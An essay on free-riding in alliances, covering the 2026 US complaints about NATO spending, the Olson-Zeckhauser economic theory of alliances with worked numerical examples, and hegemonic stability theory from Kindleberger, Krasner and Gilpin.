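# Free-riding allies and the dominant power's share of the cost of order

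## What the complaint about free-riding allies claims

Free-riding means contributing less to a shared benefit because others already provide it. In international politics, the complaint is most often about military alliances in which one member is far stronger than the rest. An alliance is a formal agreement between states to help defend one another. The best-known is the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), founded in 1949, which joins the United States and Canada with 30 other countries, nearly all of them European. In Article 5 of its founding treaty, the members pledge to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. ABC News' *Pentagon chief lashes out at NATO allies* (2026) points out that the article does not oblige any of them to provide military support.

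### The charge in 2026 and the allies' answer

On 18 June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told NATO's defence ministers in Brussels that some of the alliance's richest members "still seem to think the era of free-riding is here", as Shelton (2026) reported in *NATO*. Hegseth announced a review of American forces in Europe, to last up to six months, and warned that US payments into NATO's joint budget would fall if other allies did not "spend with urgency". According to The Washington Times (2026), he said the problem arose when the Soviet Union collapsed and too many members took the chance to cut their armies and spend the money at home, while still expecting the United States to defend them.

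President Donald Trump followed on 2 July, a few days before a NATO summit in Ankara, calling it "ridiculous" for the United States to continue a "one-sided" relationship (Aktan, 2026, *Trump says 'ridiculous' for US to maintain current support for NATO*). Ventura (2026), in *Trump Says It's 'Ridiculous' for U.S. to Maintain Current NATO Support*, quotes an earlier complaint that the country outspends every other member "to protect them, without getting any benefit", and a comparison of $999 billion in American spending with $44.3 billion in Polish spending. NATO's own estimate for the United States in 2025 was $980 billion. Both American figures cover the country's whole military budget, including the forces meant for Asia and the Middle East, so neither measures what the United States spends on defending Europe.

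Part of the quarrel has little to do with budgets. In February 2026 the United States began a war with Iran without consulting NATO. Several allies refused to let American forces use bases on their soil for attacks on Iran, which infuriated Hegseth and Trump. Cook, in *NATO chief faces challenge at summit as Trump demands loyalty*, observes that a demand for "loyalty" is "hard to capture on any chart". The refusals are also hard to call free-riding. An ally that stays out of a war because it thinks the war unwise is disagreeing with the United States, and it free-rides only if it wants the result and leaves the work to someone else.

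The allies answered that they were spending more. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, told Hegseth at the same June meeting that Europe and Canada had spent over $90 billion more in 2025 than the year before, a rise of almost 20%, according to NATO's (2026) transcript. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that Germany was doubling its defence budget within four years. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, which the heads of government issued on 8 July, gave a larger increase for 2025, more than $139 billion. The two totals probably use different price bases. Rutte's fits NATO's series in constant 2021 prices, for which Prothom Alo's *Trump lashes out at allies as key NATO summit begins* gives $571 billion for 2025 and $634 billion for 2026.

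ABC News wrote that Hegseth's comments "largely mischaracterized European policies today". That seems fair about the present, but it doesn't dispute his account of the 1990s or show how long the spending increases will last. Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026) forecasts that real growth in the allies' spending, about 10% a year since 2022, will slow to low single digits by 2030 because of debt, high borrowing costs and uneven political will. In late August, the Pentagon was still pressing allies to show how they were strengthening Europe's defence, according to ABC News' *US defense review presses NATO allies* (2026).

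### Why a sensible party lets others pay

In a simple example, a lamp on a dark lane costs $300 a year to run. A hotel owner at the end of the lane would pay up to $1,000 a year for the light because guests arrive late, and the households in four cottages along the lane would pay up to $100 each. The lamp is a public good because its light is non-excludable (nobody can keep the cottagers from walking in it) and non-rivalrous (one more walker leaves just as much light for everyone else).

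No cottager would buy the lamp alone, since it costs three times what the light is worth to one household. The hotel owner would buy it and come out $700 ahead. Once the lamp is burning, a cottager who contributes $20 gets no more light than before, so she keeps her money. She need not be mean or dishonest to do this. The hotel owner gets about 71% of the total benefit ($1,000 out of $1,400) but pays all of the cost. If each party paid in proportion to what it gained, the hotel would pay about $214. The owner pays more than that but is still better off keeping the lamp on.

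Whether the cottagers are free-riding depends on what they would do if the hotel closed. Four households could keep the lamp lit by paying $75 each, provided they could agree to. Two households would let the lane go dark, because the lamp would still cost $300 and the light would be worth only $200 to them together. So the hotel's payment explains why four households pay nothing, but two would pay nothing even without it. Someone who saw only who paid the electricity bill could not tell the two cases apart.

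If the lamp is in a walled courtyard and only those who pay get keys, many people can still share the light without using it up, but the owner can shut non-payers out. This makes the light a club good. The cottager will now pay any fee up to $100 rather than sit in the dark.

Hegseth's review makes sense as a threat only if the United States can withdraw protection from particular allies, which would make protection at least partly a club good. Hegseth said that "some countries will fail and others will pass with flying colors" (Cook, 2026, *Hegseth appears out of step in criticisms of NATO allies*). But geography limits which allies the United States can exclude. Troops in Poland who would stop a Russian advance also protect Germany behind them, whatever Germany has paid.

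Excluding allies also has a drawback. Rachel Ellehuus, who heads the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, called Hegseth's approach "protection racket framing" and said that it "telegraphs to adversaries that U.S. security commitments have a price tag". The worry is that a guarantee which lapses when an ally falls behind on its payments will deter attackers less even while it is in force. Michael Clarke, a defence scholar at King's College London whom Ventura interviewed, thinks the American promise has already lost its deterrent effect. That is a strong judgement, and only an attack could test it. In the lamp example, the owner can lock the courtyard gate without dimming the light for those inside, but a protector may be unable to exclude some allies without weakening deterrence for the rest.

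### What a hegemon supplies

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and uphold the main rules of an international order. The usual examples are the United States since 1945 and Britain in the nineteenth century. Writers credit hegemons with supplying several different things, and it matters which of them are open to free-riding.

*Deterrence* means persuading a possible attacker that an attack would do it more harm than good. NATO's deterrence ultimately depends on nuclear weapons, most of them American. In June 2026 Washington told its allies that in a crisis it would no longer send forces including an aircraft carrier with its support ships, refuelling planes and dozens of fighter jets, but ABC News reports no plan to withdraw the American nuclear weapons in Europe. The members of an alliance can share deterrence, and the treaty specifies who the members are.

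*Safe sea lanes* are the closest match to the lamp on the lane. During the war of 2026, Iran blocked much of the oil traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Trump wanted NATO allies to help get ships moving again, and Shelton notes that a German minesweeper was on its way by mid-June. Once a crew clears a mine from a strait, every ship is safe from it, whether or not its government sent a minesweeper.

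The economic items on the list are easier to withhold from particular countries. A hegemon may keep its *market open* to foreign goods and press others to do the same, but it can also set tariffs country by country. It may issue the *reserve currency*, the money that foreign central banks hold as savings and that firms use for trade (today mainly the dollar), and still bar particular countries from using its banks. In a financial panic, it may act as an *emergency lender* to foreign governments or banks when private lenders pull out. It chooses its borrowers, and money lent to one is no longer available for another, so the lending is not a public good. The calm that follows when the panic stops is a public good, because countries that borrowed nothing also benefit from it.

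Several of these things also benefit the country that supplies them, so Trump's phrase "without getting any benefit" is the weakest part of the complaint. Aktan mentions stability in Europe and the containment of the Soviet Union, and adds that observers credit the alliance with "solidifying Washington as a world power for decades". Clarke told Ventura that the present system "is the one the Americans wanted to create", since they once liked the idea of everyone depending on them. If that is right, some of what looks like a subsidy to the allies bought influence over them. How large the return has been is a separate and difficult question.

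### Three claims that people run together

The complaint of 2026, and the older literature on hegemons behind it, mixes statements that can be true or false independently of one another:

1. The dominant power pays a larger share of the cost than its size warrants.
2. Its partners pay less *because* it pays.
3. Its costs rise until they weaken it.

A dominant power could overpay for a century without declining. A partner could spend a larger share of its income than the dominant power does and still be free-riding a little, if it would spend more without the alliance. An empire could also exhaust itself in wars its allies did not want, and free-riding would then have nothing to do with its fall.

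Spending records can settle most of the argument about shares once people agree on a measure, but they rarely agree. Trump compared spending in dollars, and by that measure the United States spends far more than Poland. The common alternative is the defence burden, a country's military spending as a percentage of its national output (gross national product in older data, gross domestic product, or GDP, in newer data). ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), a survey by an Estonian think tank, reports a NATO estimate of 4.68% for Poland in 2026, while The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) gives about 3.2% for the United States, so Poland ranks higher by this measure. The defence burden is a better guide to whether a country pays "more than its size warrants" because it adjusts for size, but it doesn't measure who gains most from the spending. The economists Mancur Olson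 and Richard Zeckhauser, whose 1966 model founded the economic theory of alliances, compared costs with benefits, but governments don't publish figures for the benefits.

The word "because" in the statement about partners is much harder to test, since nobody directly observes what the allies would have spent if the United States had spent less. European budgets fell in the 1990s, as Hegseth says, but the Soviet collapse had also reduced the threat they were there to meet, and a country that had never relied on anyone would have cut its army too. The recent increases are just as ambiguous, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American pressure and growing doubt about American help all push budgets up. Janes puts Estonia and Latvia at about 5.5% of GDP and attributes this to their closeness to Russia and their sense of threat, while Iceland spends less than 1%. Fear of Russia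 would produce a pattern like that with or without free-riding.

Researchers have two main tools for separating these causes. They can track many countries over many years and estimate how one ally's budget changes when another's does, controlling for threats and income. Or they can run laboratory experiments in which one player is richer than the rest and record who pays into a common pot. The statistical studies cover real alliances, but researchers cannot repeat events with one cause changed. They can control the causes in an experiment, but the participants play for a few dollars and face no military threat.

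The claim that costs rise until they weaken the dominant power is about change over decades, so a snapshot of unequal budgets cannot support it. Recent American figures have moved the other way. The National reports that the US defence burden fell from 3.71% in 2014 to about 3.2% now, and ICDS reports that the European and Canadian share of NATO's spending rose from 30.3% in 2021 to 42.7% in 2026. This is only modest evidence against the claim, because a dozen years is short for the decline of a great power and military budgets are only one kind of cost. American officials also say that they must be able to plan for two conflicts at once, one of them with China, and that can strain a country even while its defence burden falls.

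Evidence that the cost of protection has risen faster than the protector's economy has grown, and that partners have not made up the difference, would support the complaint. Relevant sources include the histories of earlier empires and estimates of what protection costs and what it brings back in trade, cheaper borrowing or influence. The returns matter because a protector can pay the whole cost and still gain, as the hotel owner did when he paid for the lamp and was still $700 better off each year. The lamp would ruin him only if he kept paying for it out of habit after its running cost had more than tripled or he had lost most of his late guests.

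The same questions arise for a dominant AI actor, meaning a state, company or AI system whose AI capabilities far exceed everyone else's. If it provided security for others, would they leave it to pay for that security, and would the costs then grow until the dominant actor was weakened?

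## The economic model of why the largest ally pays most

The hotel owner in the lamp example had an easy decision because a lamp is either lit or dark. A government can buy any amount of defence, so it has to decide how much to add to what its allies already provide. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser worked out what happens when each ally makes that decision separately and in its own interest. American complaints about NATO were already familiar by then, and some people attributed the gap in contributions to Americans' superior morals. Olson and Zeckhauser wanted to see how much of the gap national interest alone could explain.

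### Each ally's choice

A country with no allies buys defence until the most money it would give up for one more unit equals that unit's price. Economists call the first amount the *marginal rate of substitution* (MRS) and the second the *marginal cost* (MC).

Now suppose the country joins an alliance and its partner's forces protect it as well. Olson and Zeckhauser treat this free protection as a rise in income. A country that receives $10 billion of defence from an ally is about as well off as if it had an extra $10 billion of its own, and it will usually want to spend much of that on other things. If it puts a tenth of any extra income into defence, it wants $1 billion more defence in total. It has received $10 billion, so it cuts its own defence budget by $9 billion.

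A country's *reaction curve* shows the defence budget it would choose for every budget its ally might choose. The equilibrium is the point where the two countries' curves cross, because neither would change its budget there given the other's. If one country wants far more defence than the other, its curve lies outside the other's everywhere, so the curves never cross and that country provides all the defence itself.

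Suppose, for example, that two allies have G units of defence in total and that each unit costs 1. The benefit is 200 ln G to the large country and 100 ln G to the small one. The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly as G grows, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. With G units in place, one more is worth 200/G to the large country and 100/G to the small one. Alone, the large country would stop at 200 units, where 200/200 equals the price of 1, and the small country would stop at 100.

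Suppose they form an alliance and at first keep their budgets unchanged. Together they have 300 units, and one more is worth only 0.67 to the large country and 0.33 to the small one, so both would like to cut. The small country already gets 200 units from its partner, twice what it would buy for itself, so it drops to zero. The large country then gets nothing from its partner and keeps buying 200. The result is the same if the large country moves first. It cuts to 100, the small country still drops to zero, and the large country returns to 200.

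That outcome is extreme partly because the example ignores income effects, so each country cuts its budget by a full dollar for every dollar of free defence. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that income effects reduce the imbalance but don't remove it. They imagine two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that differ only in that Big has twice the population and twice the output. Suppose Big provides twice as much defence as Little, in proportion to its size. Both enjoy the same total, but an extra unit protects twice as many people in Big, so Big's MRS is double Little's while the price is the same for both. Either Big therefore wants to provide more or Little wants to provide less.

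The correction for income effects can also be small. If each country always devotes a tenth of its resources to defence, counting the free protection it gets from the other as a resource, the smaller country still pays nothing unless its economy is more than nine-tenths the size of the larger one's.

### Too little defence and a lopsided bill

When several allies contribute and each looks only to its own benefit, every one of them stops at the same place:

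MRS₁ = MRS₂ = … = MC

But a unit of shared defence protects all of them at once, so its worth to the alliance is the sum of what it is worth to each member. The allies as a group should go on buying until that sum has fallen to the price:

MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … = MC

In the example, with 200 units in place, the next unit costs 1 and is worth 1 to the large country and 0.5 to the small one, or 1.5 in total. The optimum is 300 units, where the next unit is worth 0.67 to the large country and 0.33 to the small one, which together equal its price. Going from 200 to 300 would cost 100 and bring the two countries benefits worth about 122, but neither will buy those units because it would not get back what it paid.

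The second result is that the large country bears the whole cost, though it receives only two-thirds of the benefit. The small country, like the cottagers, would be wasting its money if it paid. Shimizu (2015), in *Economics of Alliances*, traces this "exploitation hypothesis" to Olson's 1965 book about small groups whose members differ in how much they want something.

Olson and Zeckhauser define the larger ally as the one that places the higher absolute value on the shared defence. A country may value it highly because it has a high national income or because it borders the enemy. If two allies have equal incomes and one is more worried, the worried one pays more than its share of the benefit. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since anyone can redescribe a small country with a big military budget as one that values defence highly. To make the prediction testable, Olson and Zeckhauser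 used national output as a proxy for valuation, and in 1964 NATO's bigger economies tended to have heavier defence burdens.

They drew no moral from this and did not claim that costs *ought* to match benefits. They thought lectures about fair shares would be "divisive and harmful even to American interests in the long run", and useless because it was in small allies' interests to contribute little. A footnote describes a Yale thesis by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou, which used British income-tax rates as the standard of fairness and found that the United States was paying about the right amount.

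### When allies don't cut back

Olson and Zeckhauser expected the pattern to weaken in severe danger. A country fighting for survival may put all of any gain into more defence, so that an ally's help leaves its own defence budget unchanged. They called defence in such conditions a "superior good". Britain, for example, kept up its own war effort as American mobilisation strengthened the Allied side between 1941 and 1944. This exception affects only how allies divide the cost, and they still buy too little defence if each counts only its own benefit.

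Another solution is to share the cost of each additional unit. Normally an ally pays the full price of whatever it adds but gets only part of the benefit. If the two countries agree instead that the large one will pay two-thirds of the cost of every unit and the small one a third, a unit costs them 0.67 and 0.33 respectively. At those prices, both want 300 units.

NATO used negotiated percentages of this kind for its common infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots. Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960 imply that the United States had 63% of the members' combined national income and did 74% of their military spending, but paid only 37% of the infrastructure bill. Smaller economies tended to devote a larger share of their income to infrastructure than bigger ones did. This pattern fits the theory, but the small members also had other reasons to pay, because the depots and pipelines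 stood in continental Europe, became the property of the host countries and brought them foreign currency. Olson and Zeckhauser list these reasons themselves, and their comparison cannot separate them from the effect of the percentages.

The worked example suggests why governments would find it hard to extend the method to their main forces. The small country now gets 200 units free. Under the two-to-one split it would get 300 and pay 100, but it would refuse because the extra units are worth only about 41 to it. An agreement that covered only the units beyond 200 would suit both countries. The large one would pay 67 for benefits worth 81, and the small one 33 for benefits worth 41. The alliance would then have the right amount of defence, but the large country would still pay 89% of the total. Olson and Zeckhauser write that cost sharing could solve the problem of undersupply, but say only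 that it "might" reduce the inequality.

It can be efficient for a dominant power to do most of an alliance's military work if it has the cheapest forces and its partners compensate it in other ways. Olson and Zeckhauser (1967), in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*, dropped the assumption that defence costs every ally the same. If some countries produce it more cheaply, they should produce more of it, and the rest should send them other goods in exchange. In their illustration, the United States provides the missiles, Britain the navy and Turkey the infantry. When allies choose independently, they buy too little defence and also buy it in the wrong places.

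### Joint products

In the model so far, each country's forces serve only to protect the alliance. Real armies also serve purposes that no ally shares. In 1964, while fighting an independence movement in Angola, Portugal spent 7.7% of its national output on defence, the second-highest share in NATO after the United States. Portugal raised its troops for its own purposes, though they may also have added to NATO's strength, as Olson and Zeckhauser remark.

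To put this into the example, let the large country get an extra benefit of 20 ln g from its own outlay g, and the small country 10 ln g from its own. Alone they would buy 220 and 110 units. In an alliance each stops where the shared worth and the private worth of one more unit add up to the price:

Large country: 200/G + 20/g = 1

Small country: 100/G + 10/g = 1

In the solution, the large country buys about 204 units and the small one, which bought none without the private benefit, buys about 18. With 222 units in place, one more is worth only 0.45 to the small country as common defence, but at an outlay of 18 it also brings a private benefit of 0.55, which together equal its cost of 1. The small country is still free-riding heavily, since it would buy 110 units if it had no ally.

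The economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors built the *joint-product model*, in which one military outlay yields several outputs, only some of which allies can share. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch 2000) gives nuclear deterrence as the fully shared output. A missile submarine deters an attack on 18 allies as effectively as on 15, as long as the enemy believes that its owner would retaliate for any of them. American troops and their families in West Germany helped make that threat believable, because an invasion would have killed them too.

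Conventional forces are different because commanders can post them on one border and leave another open, and an army covering a longer front is spread thinner. Some military spending helps only the country that pays for it, such as what Britain spent to retake the Falkland Islands in 1982, or what Greece and Turkey spend on the forces that guard the two halves of Cyprus against each other.

How much the small ally free-rides depends on what share of the benefit stays with the country that pays. In the table, the "half" row splits the original 200 and 100 equally between shared and private benefits, and the "all" row makes them entirely private.

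| Private part of the benefit | Large country buys | Small country buys | Small country's share of the cost | Optimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 0% | 300 |
| One-eleventh (the case above) | 204 | 18 | 8% | 330 |
| Half | 173 | 63 | 27% | 300 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 33% | 300 |

A small private benefit gets the small country to pay something but barely reduces the shortage. The allies buy 222 units out of an optimal 330, about the same two-thirds as the 200 out of 300 they buy without it. When half the benefit is private, the small country pays 27% of the cost and the allies buy 79% of the optimum.

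Sandler and Murdoch argue that an alliance's place on this scale depends on its military doctrine. Until 1967 NATO planned to answer a Soviet attack with massive nuclear retaliation, so small allies had little to gain from tanks of their own. It then adopted "flexible response", a plan to meet an attack with a similar level of force and escalate only if necessary. Under that plan, a country with weak conventional forces would suffer for that weakness, so it had a reason to pay for stronger ones.

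Alliances before the nuclear age fit the original model badly. Harrison (2019), in *The Cold War*, a set of lectures on the economics of war, cites the political scientist Wallace Thies's finding that in five of seven alliances before 1945 the smaller and poorer partners tended to carry the heavier burdens. One ally's army could not easily replace another's, because it often could not reach the place under threat. Austria could not leave its defence in the Balkans to Germany, which could do little there. Belgium and Czechoslovakia, however, could free-ride on France because French forces directly threatened Germany, their common neighbour.

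The joint-product model fits all these cases, but it would also fit almost any other division of costs, because nobody can observe how much of a country's military budget buys private benefits. It makes a real prediction only when the researcher fixes that share beforehand, for example from the date of a change in doctrine.

Allies that distrust one another keep bigger armies, which also deter the common enemy. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore concluded that the United States should perhaps not hope for too much unity with its partners, because such unity "might prove extremely expensive".

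### Why the threat to leave is weak

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that a large country would usually fail if it tried to make its allies pay more by threatening to withdraw its protection. Alliance treaties commit their members to one another but seldom fix how they will divide the cost, so a large country gives up its strongest bargaining threat when it signs. Even without a treaty, it would hurt itself by letting a friendly country fall, because the common enemy would grow stronger. The harm might also be irreversible. If the United States had disarmed to press the Europeans to contribute more, it could have lost its own independence to the Soviet Union before they responded.

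In the example with purely shared benefits, the large country would be better off if it could commit to spending nothing. The small country would then buy 100 units itself, and the large country would lose benefits worth 139 but save 200. The commitment isn't credible, because with only 100 units in place, the next one is worth 2 to the large country and costs 1, so it would buy more until the total reached 200 again. The small country can foresee that any unit it bought would only lead the large country to buy one fewer, so it buys none.

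The large country can shift the cost to the small one if it really loses interest in the defence, but not by bluffing. If it came to value the defence at only 90 ln G, the small country would pay the whole bill without any threat, although total spending would fall to 100.

All this assumes that the small country knows what its partner intends. In *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing*, Blankenship (2024) argues that threats of abandonment have often worked, and cites the pressure that Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon put on West Germany and South Korea. He recommends "conditional pressure", which combines a threat to leave if the ally doesn't contribute with an assurance of protection if it does.

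The large country's assurance that it will stay if the small one pays matters as much as its threat to leave. Suppose the large country demands that the small one pay for 50 of the 200 units. If the small country refuses and its partner leaves, it must buy 100 units for itself and ends up 169 worse off than before. Paying 50 makes sense if refusing carries more than about a 30% risk of abandonment and paying carries none. But if the small country thinks its partner is equally likely to leave whether or not it pays, it has no reason to pay, however high the risk.

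A protector that has worked to reassure an ally will find it harder to make that ally doubt its protection. Defense Priorities' *Achieving burden sharing* (2025) identifies the allies that feel surest of American help, such as hosts of large American forces, as the most likely to leave the costs to others. Stationing soldiers in an ally's territory makes a nuclear guarantee believable, but it also makes a threat to abandon that ally hard to believe.

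The protector may not want its allies to take on a full share of the defence burden. Olson and Zeckhauser observe in a footnote that an ally can offer policy concessions instead of troops in return for protection, but their 1966 model leaves this exchange out of its main calculation. Blankenship's argument centres on it. Allies that depend on the United States host its bases, join its sanctions and hold its currency, and an ally that can defend itself has less reason to do so. France, with strong forces and its own nuclear weapons, left NATO's military command in the 1960s and exchanged large dollar reserves for gold. *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, an extract from Blankenship's book in The National Interest, examines why the Nixon administration held back from asking Japan for a much larger military role in the early 1970s, even though Nixon's declared policy was to hand more of the work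 to allies.

In Fang and Ramsay's *Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances* (2010), the leading country has a different source of leverage, the option to look for another partner. It proposes a joint action that costs more than it is worth to any one country but less than it is worth to two, such as one that costs 1.4 and gives each participant a gain of 1. The ally offers a contribution, and the leading country either accepts it or pays to search for an outsider who might offer more.

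When searching for outside offers costs the initiator too much to be worthwhile, the ally offers 0.4, the least that will make the action go ahead. The initiator pays 1 and breaks even, while the ally keeps a gain of 0.6. Fang and Ramsay call this the initiator's disadvantage, and it arises between countries of equal size that gain equally. Suppose instead that a search costs 0.08 and outside offers are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. In the last round of bargaining, the ally must then offer 0.6 to prevent the search. If searching is almost free, preventing it would cost the ally so much that it would rather offer less and risk the search.

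The two political scientists use this to explain why the other NATO members spent more in the 1970s, when the Cold War blocs had loosened and Washington had more potential partners, and why the United States turned to ad hoc coalitions after the Cold War. They also cite the alliances of 1914, in which rich Britain and Germany contributed less than poorer Russia and Austria-Hungary. Their account relies on a single variable, the cost of searching, but they infer it from the general state of world politics rather than measuring it. The account also fits expeditions better than standing defence, because the United States could look for new partners for a war in the Gulf but could not have found a substitute for West Germany on the border with the Soviet bloc.

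### When efforts don't simply add up

The calculations so far have added together the allies' contributions to shared defence. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that addition is only one possible *aggregation rule*, the rule by which separate efforts combine into the shared benefit. A different rule can change who pays, as the example of the original two countries shows.

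Patrols along a shipping lane roughly follow the *sum* rule, because ten ships give the same cover whether they come from one navy or five. The earlier example, in which the large country buys 200 and the small one buys nothing, also follows this rule.

Breaking an enemy's code is closer to *best shot*, where only the largest single effort counts. Once one ally has read the messages and passed them on, a second, weaker team adds nothing. The large country may again buy 200 units while the small one buys none. In a second equilibrium, the small country buys 100 units and the large one buys none, because doubling the result would require it to buy all 200 units itself, at a cost of 200, for an improvement worth 139. Under this rule one country pays the whole cost, and it need not be the larger one.

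A sea dike around an island follows the *weakest-link* rule. Each landowner maintains one stretch, and the water comes in over the lowest. Extra height on the large country's stretch is useless unless the small country matches it, and the small country won't go above 100. Without an agreement, the best they can reach is 100 each. The small country then pays half the cost for a third of the benefit, the reverse of the exploitation hypothesis. They could also get stuck at a lower level, such as 50 each, if each expects the other to stop there. The optimum is 150 each, and the large country would gain by covering about a fifth of its neighbour's additional cost to reach it.

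People seem able to handle these situations, at least in simple games. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), players who took turns behaved much as the theory predicts under all three rules, while the behavior of players who chose at the same time partly matched the predictions.

An alliance usually involves more than one kind of protection. One ally's large nuclear arsenal can provide most of the deterrence, which resembles best shot, and a dominant power that supplies it can expect to pay for nearly all of it. A defended front is partly like the dike, because its protection depends on its weakest section. Sandler and Murdoch describe NATO members that neglected their conventional forces after 1967 as weak links that might draw an attack. The dominant power can't fully protect such a front by spending more at home, so it has good reason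 to subsidise its weakest partner.

### Why an unequal burden need not grow

Although the arithmetic shows that sensible governments with no ill will can end up dividing costs very unequally, it cannot show that NATO's division came about this way. A country with interests on every continent would outspend its allies even if each of them paid in full for its own defence.

The model also gives no reason to expect the large country's burden to rise. In the pure shared case, it spends 200 with or without an ally. Free-riding denies it a possible saving but adds nothing to what it would pay alone. The equations don't include time, so its spending changes only if the inputs change. A more dangerous enemy might raise the 200 to 300, but the country would then spend 300 without an ally too. If the small country prospered until it would spend more than 200 alone, it would become the "large" ally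 and pay the whole cost. By this logic, a protector in relative decline would eventually pass the burden to its ally.

More allies can raise the cost when protecting them stretches the same forces further. In Sandler and Murdoch's example, three square countries in a row have 12 sides to guard if they stand alone but only 8 as an alliance, because the inner borders no longer need troops. A fourth country some distance away adds all four of its sides. For this reason, Sandler and Murdoch thought in 2000 that the Baltic states had little to offer NATO and were unlikely to get in. All three joined in 2004, so the members must have considered something other than border length.

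Growth of that kind comes from decisions to protect more places, and the model does not cover those decisions. The political scientist Robert Gilpin held that the costs of dominance tend to rise faster than the dominant power's ability to pay them. Anyone who shares that view has to explain why the costs keep rising.

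## Hegemonic stability theory and why costs are expected to rise

Gilpin's answer belongs to hegemonic stability theory, the claim that an open and stable international order needs one dominant state to provide it. Robert Keohane, a political scientist who doubted the claim, gave it that name in 1980. The idea came from the economist Charles Kindleberger, who wanted to know why the slump of 1929 spread so far and lasted so long.

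### Kindleberger's missing stabiliser

Kindleberger lived through the Depression as a young man, and after the war he worked at the US State Department on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for western Europe. In *A Really Big Question*, a chapter on the history of the field, Cohen (2008) calls the theory "the Marshall Plan writ large".

In *The World in Depression* (1973), Kindleberger gave the stabilising country three jobs. It keeps its market open to "distress goods", which producers have to sell at almost any price because nobody else will take them. It makes long-term loans abroad and lends more when business is slack. In a panic it "discounts", handing over cash at once for sound assets that the holder can't sell quickly.

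Each job interrupts a chain of losses. When the price of wheat halves, a country that exports it buys fewer machines, so the country that makes the machines earns less and cuts its own imports. If a big market keeps buying wheat, or a lender supports the exporter until it recovers, the chain stops early. The emergency cash is for panics. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, describe how the crisis of 1931 began in Vienna, a minor financial centre, and reached Berlin, London and New York. It spread partly because German banks held deposits in Vienna and London banks had lent to German firms, and partly through fear, since investors couldn't tell which other banks were in trouble.

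In Kindleberger's account, Britain had done these jobs until 1913 but no longer had the money by 1929. The United States did, but its leaders did not yet see the world economy as their responsibility. Congress raised tariffs in 1930 with the Smoot-Hawley Act, and Britain gave up free trade over the next two years.

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Great Depression mainly on American monetary policy, an explanation Kindleberger thought too narrow and too centred on one country. If they were right, a better-run Federal Reserve could have prevented much of the damage without any country taking charge of the world economy.

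Kindleberger returned to the subject in a 1981 article on dominance and leadership whose title includes "free rides". Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, summarise the reasoning: a stable world economy is a public good, so small and medium-sized countries will free-ride on it, and a world made up only of such countries will supply too little of it. A leader must therefore accept what Kindleberger called in 1973 "an undue share of the burdens".

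This is close to Olson and Zeckhauser's exploitation hypothesis, applied to the world economy instead of defense, and it doesn't imply that the burden grows. Kindleberger feared that the leader would stop leading, and Eichengreen and DeLong report that he expected American willingness to falter in later generations. Leading also costs less than the word "burden" suggests, because consumers gain from cheap imports of distress goods and lenders earn interest. The costs fall mainly in bad years, when the leader's own producers are demanding tariffs and its foreign borrowers may default.

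### Krasner's hegemon serves itself

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, dropped the idea that the dominant state makes a sacrifice. He assumed that governments care about four things that trade affects: national income, growth, social stability and political power. A state much larger and more advanced than its partners does well on all four when markets are open. Its income rises, and so does its growth as long as it keeps its technological lead. Foreign competition causes little disruption, because trade is a small part of its economy and its skilled workers can change jobs more easily than unskilled ones.

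The large country also gains leverage. Suppose trade makes up 10% of its economy and 50% of its partner's. Both would lose if the large country closed its border, but the partner would lose far more relative to the size of its economy, so the large country can threaten closure to get other things it wants.

Small states tend to want openness as well, since they gain the most from trade relative to their size and have little power to lose. Medium-sized states may need persuading, and the hegemon can offer them access to its market, withhold aid, or undercut their exports in other countries. Krasner thought military force was an inefficient way to change a state's trade policy.

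Krasner tested the argument on six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, and it explained three of them. Tariffs fell while Britain was rising, rose after 1879 as its lead shrank, and fell again after 1945 under American leadership. Under the theory, trade should also have opened between the wars, when the United States was the strongest economy and still gaining, but American tariffs rose. Krasner attributed the exceptions to domestic groups that earlier policies had made powerful and that kept both Britain and the United States from changing course when their interests changed. That explanation is plausible, but relying on domestic politics in half the cases makes this theory of state power weaker than it first appeared.

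Krasner also thought the hegemon's own success could endanger it, because open flows of capital and technology can draw resources away from its economy and let its competitors learn how to build the same industries. Gilpin made this part of a general account of decline in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981).

### Gilpin's reasons for rising costs

Gilpin argues that states expand as long as the next gain is worth more than it costs. They make the least costly gains first, so each further step costs more, until the cost matches the benefit and expansion stops. A state could in principle stay at that point forever, but Gilpin expects the position to become increasingly hard to afford.

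Robert Gilpin divides a country's income into protection, consumption and investment. Money for the army has to come out of the other two, and because people resist cuts in their living standards, investment usually suffers. Lower investment slows growth, which makes future protection harder to afford. In his example, the Dutch Republic raised land taxes in the seventeenth century to pay for fleets and armies. The taxes made food more expensive, so workers demanded higher wages and Dutch goods became less competitive abroad.

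Gilpin gives several reasons why the squeeze should tighten over time, and only one of them is about free-riding.

| Reason | Mechanism | Needs free-riding partners? |
|---|---|---|
| Partners leave the cost to the dominant power | It will defend the order in its own interest anyway, so they have little reason to pay | Yes |
| Weapons and soldiers become dearer | The most effective arms keep rising in price, and a rich society has to pay more for recruits | No |
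| Consumption outgrows output | More and more people expect private comforts and public services | No |
| The economy matures | Innovations run their course, and workers move into services, where productivity rises more slowly | No |
| Skills spread to rivals | Competitors copy the leader's techniques, so it must spend more to stay ahead | No |

He also cites the corrupting effect of affluence, an idea that dates back to the Greek historian Polybius. This effect is still hard to measure.

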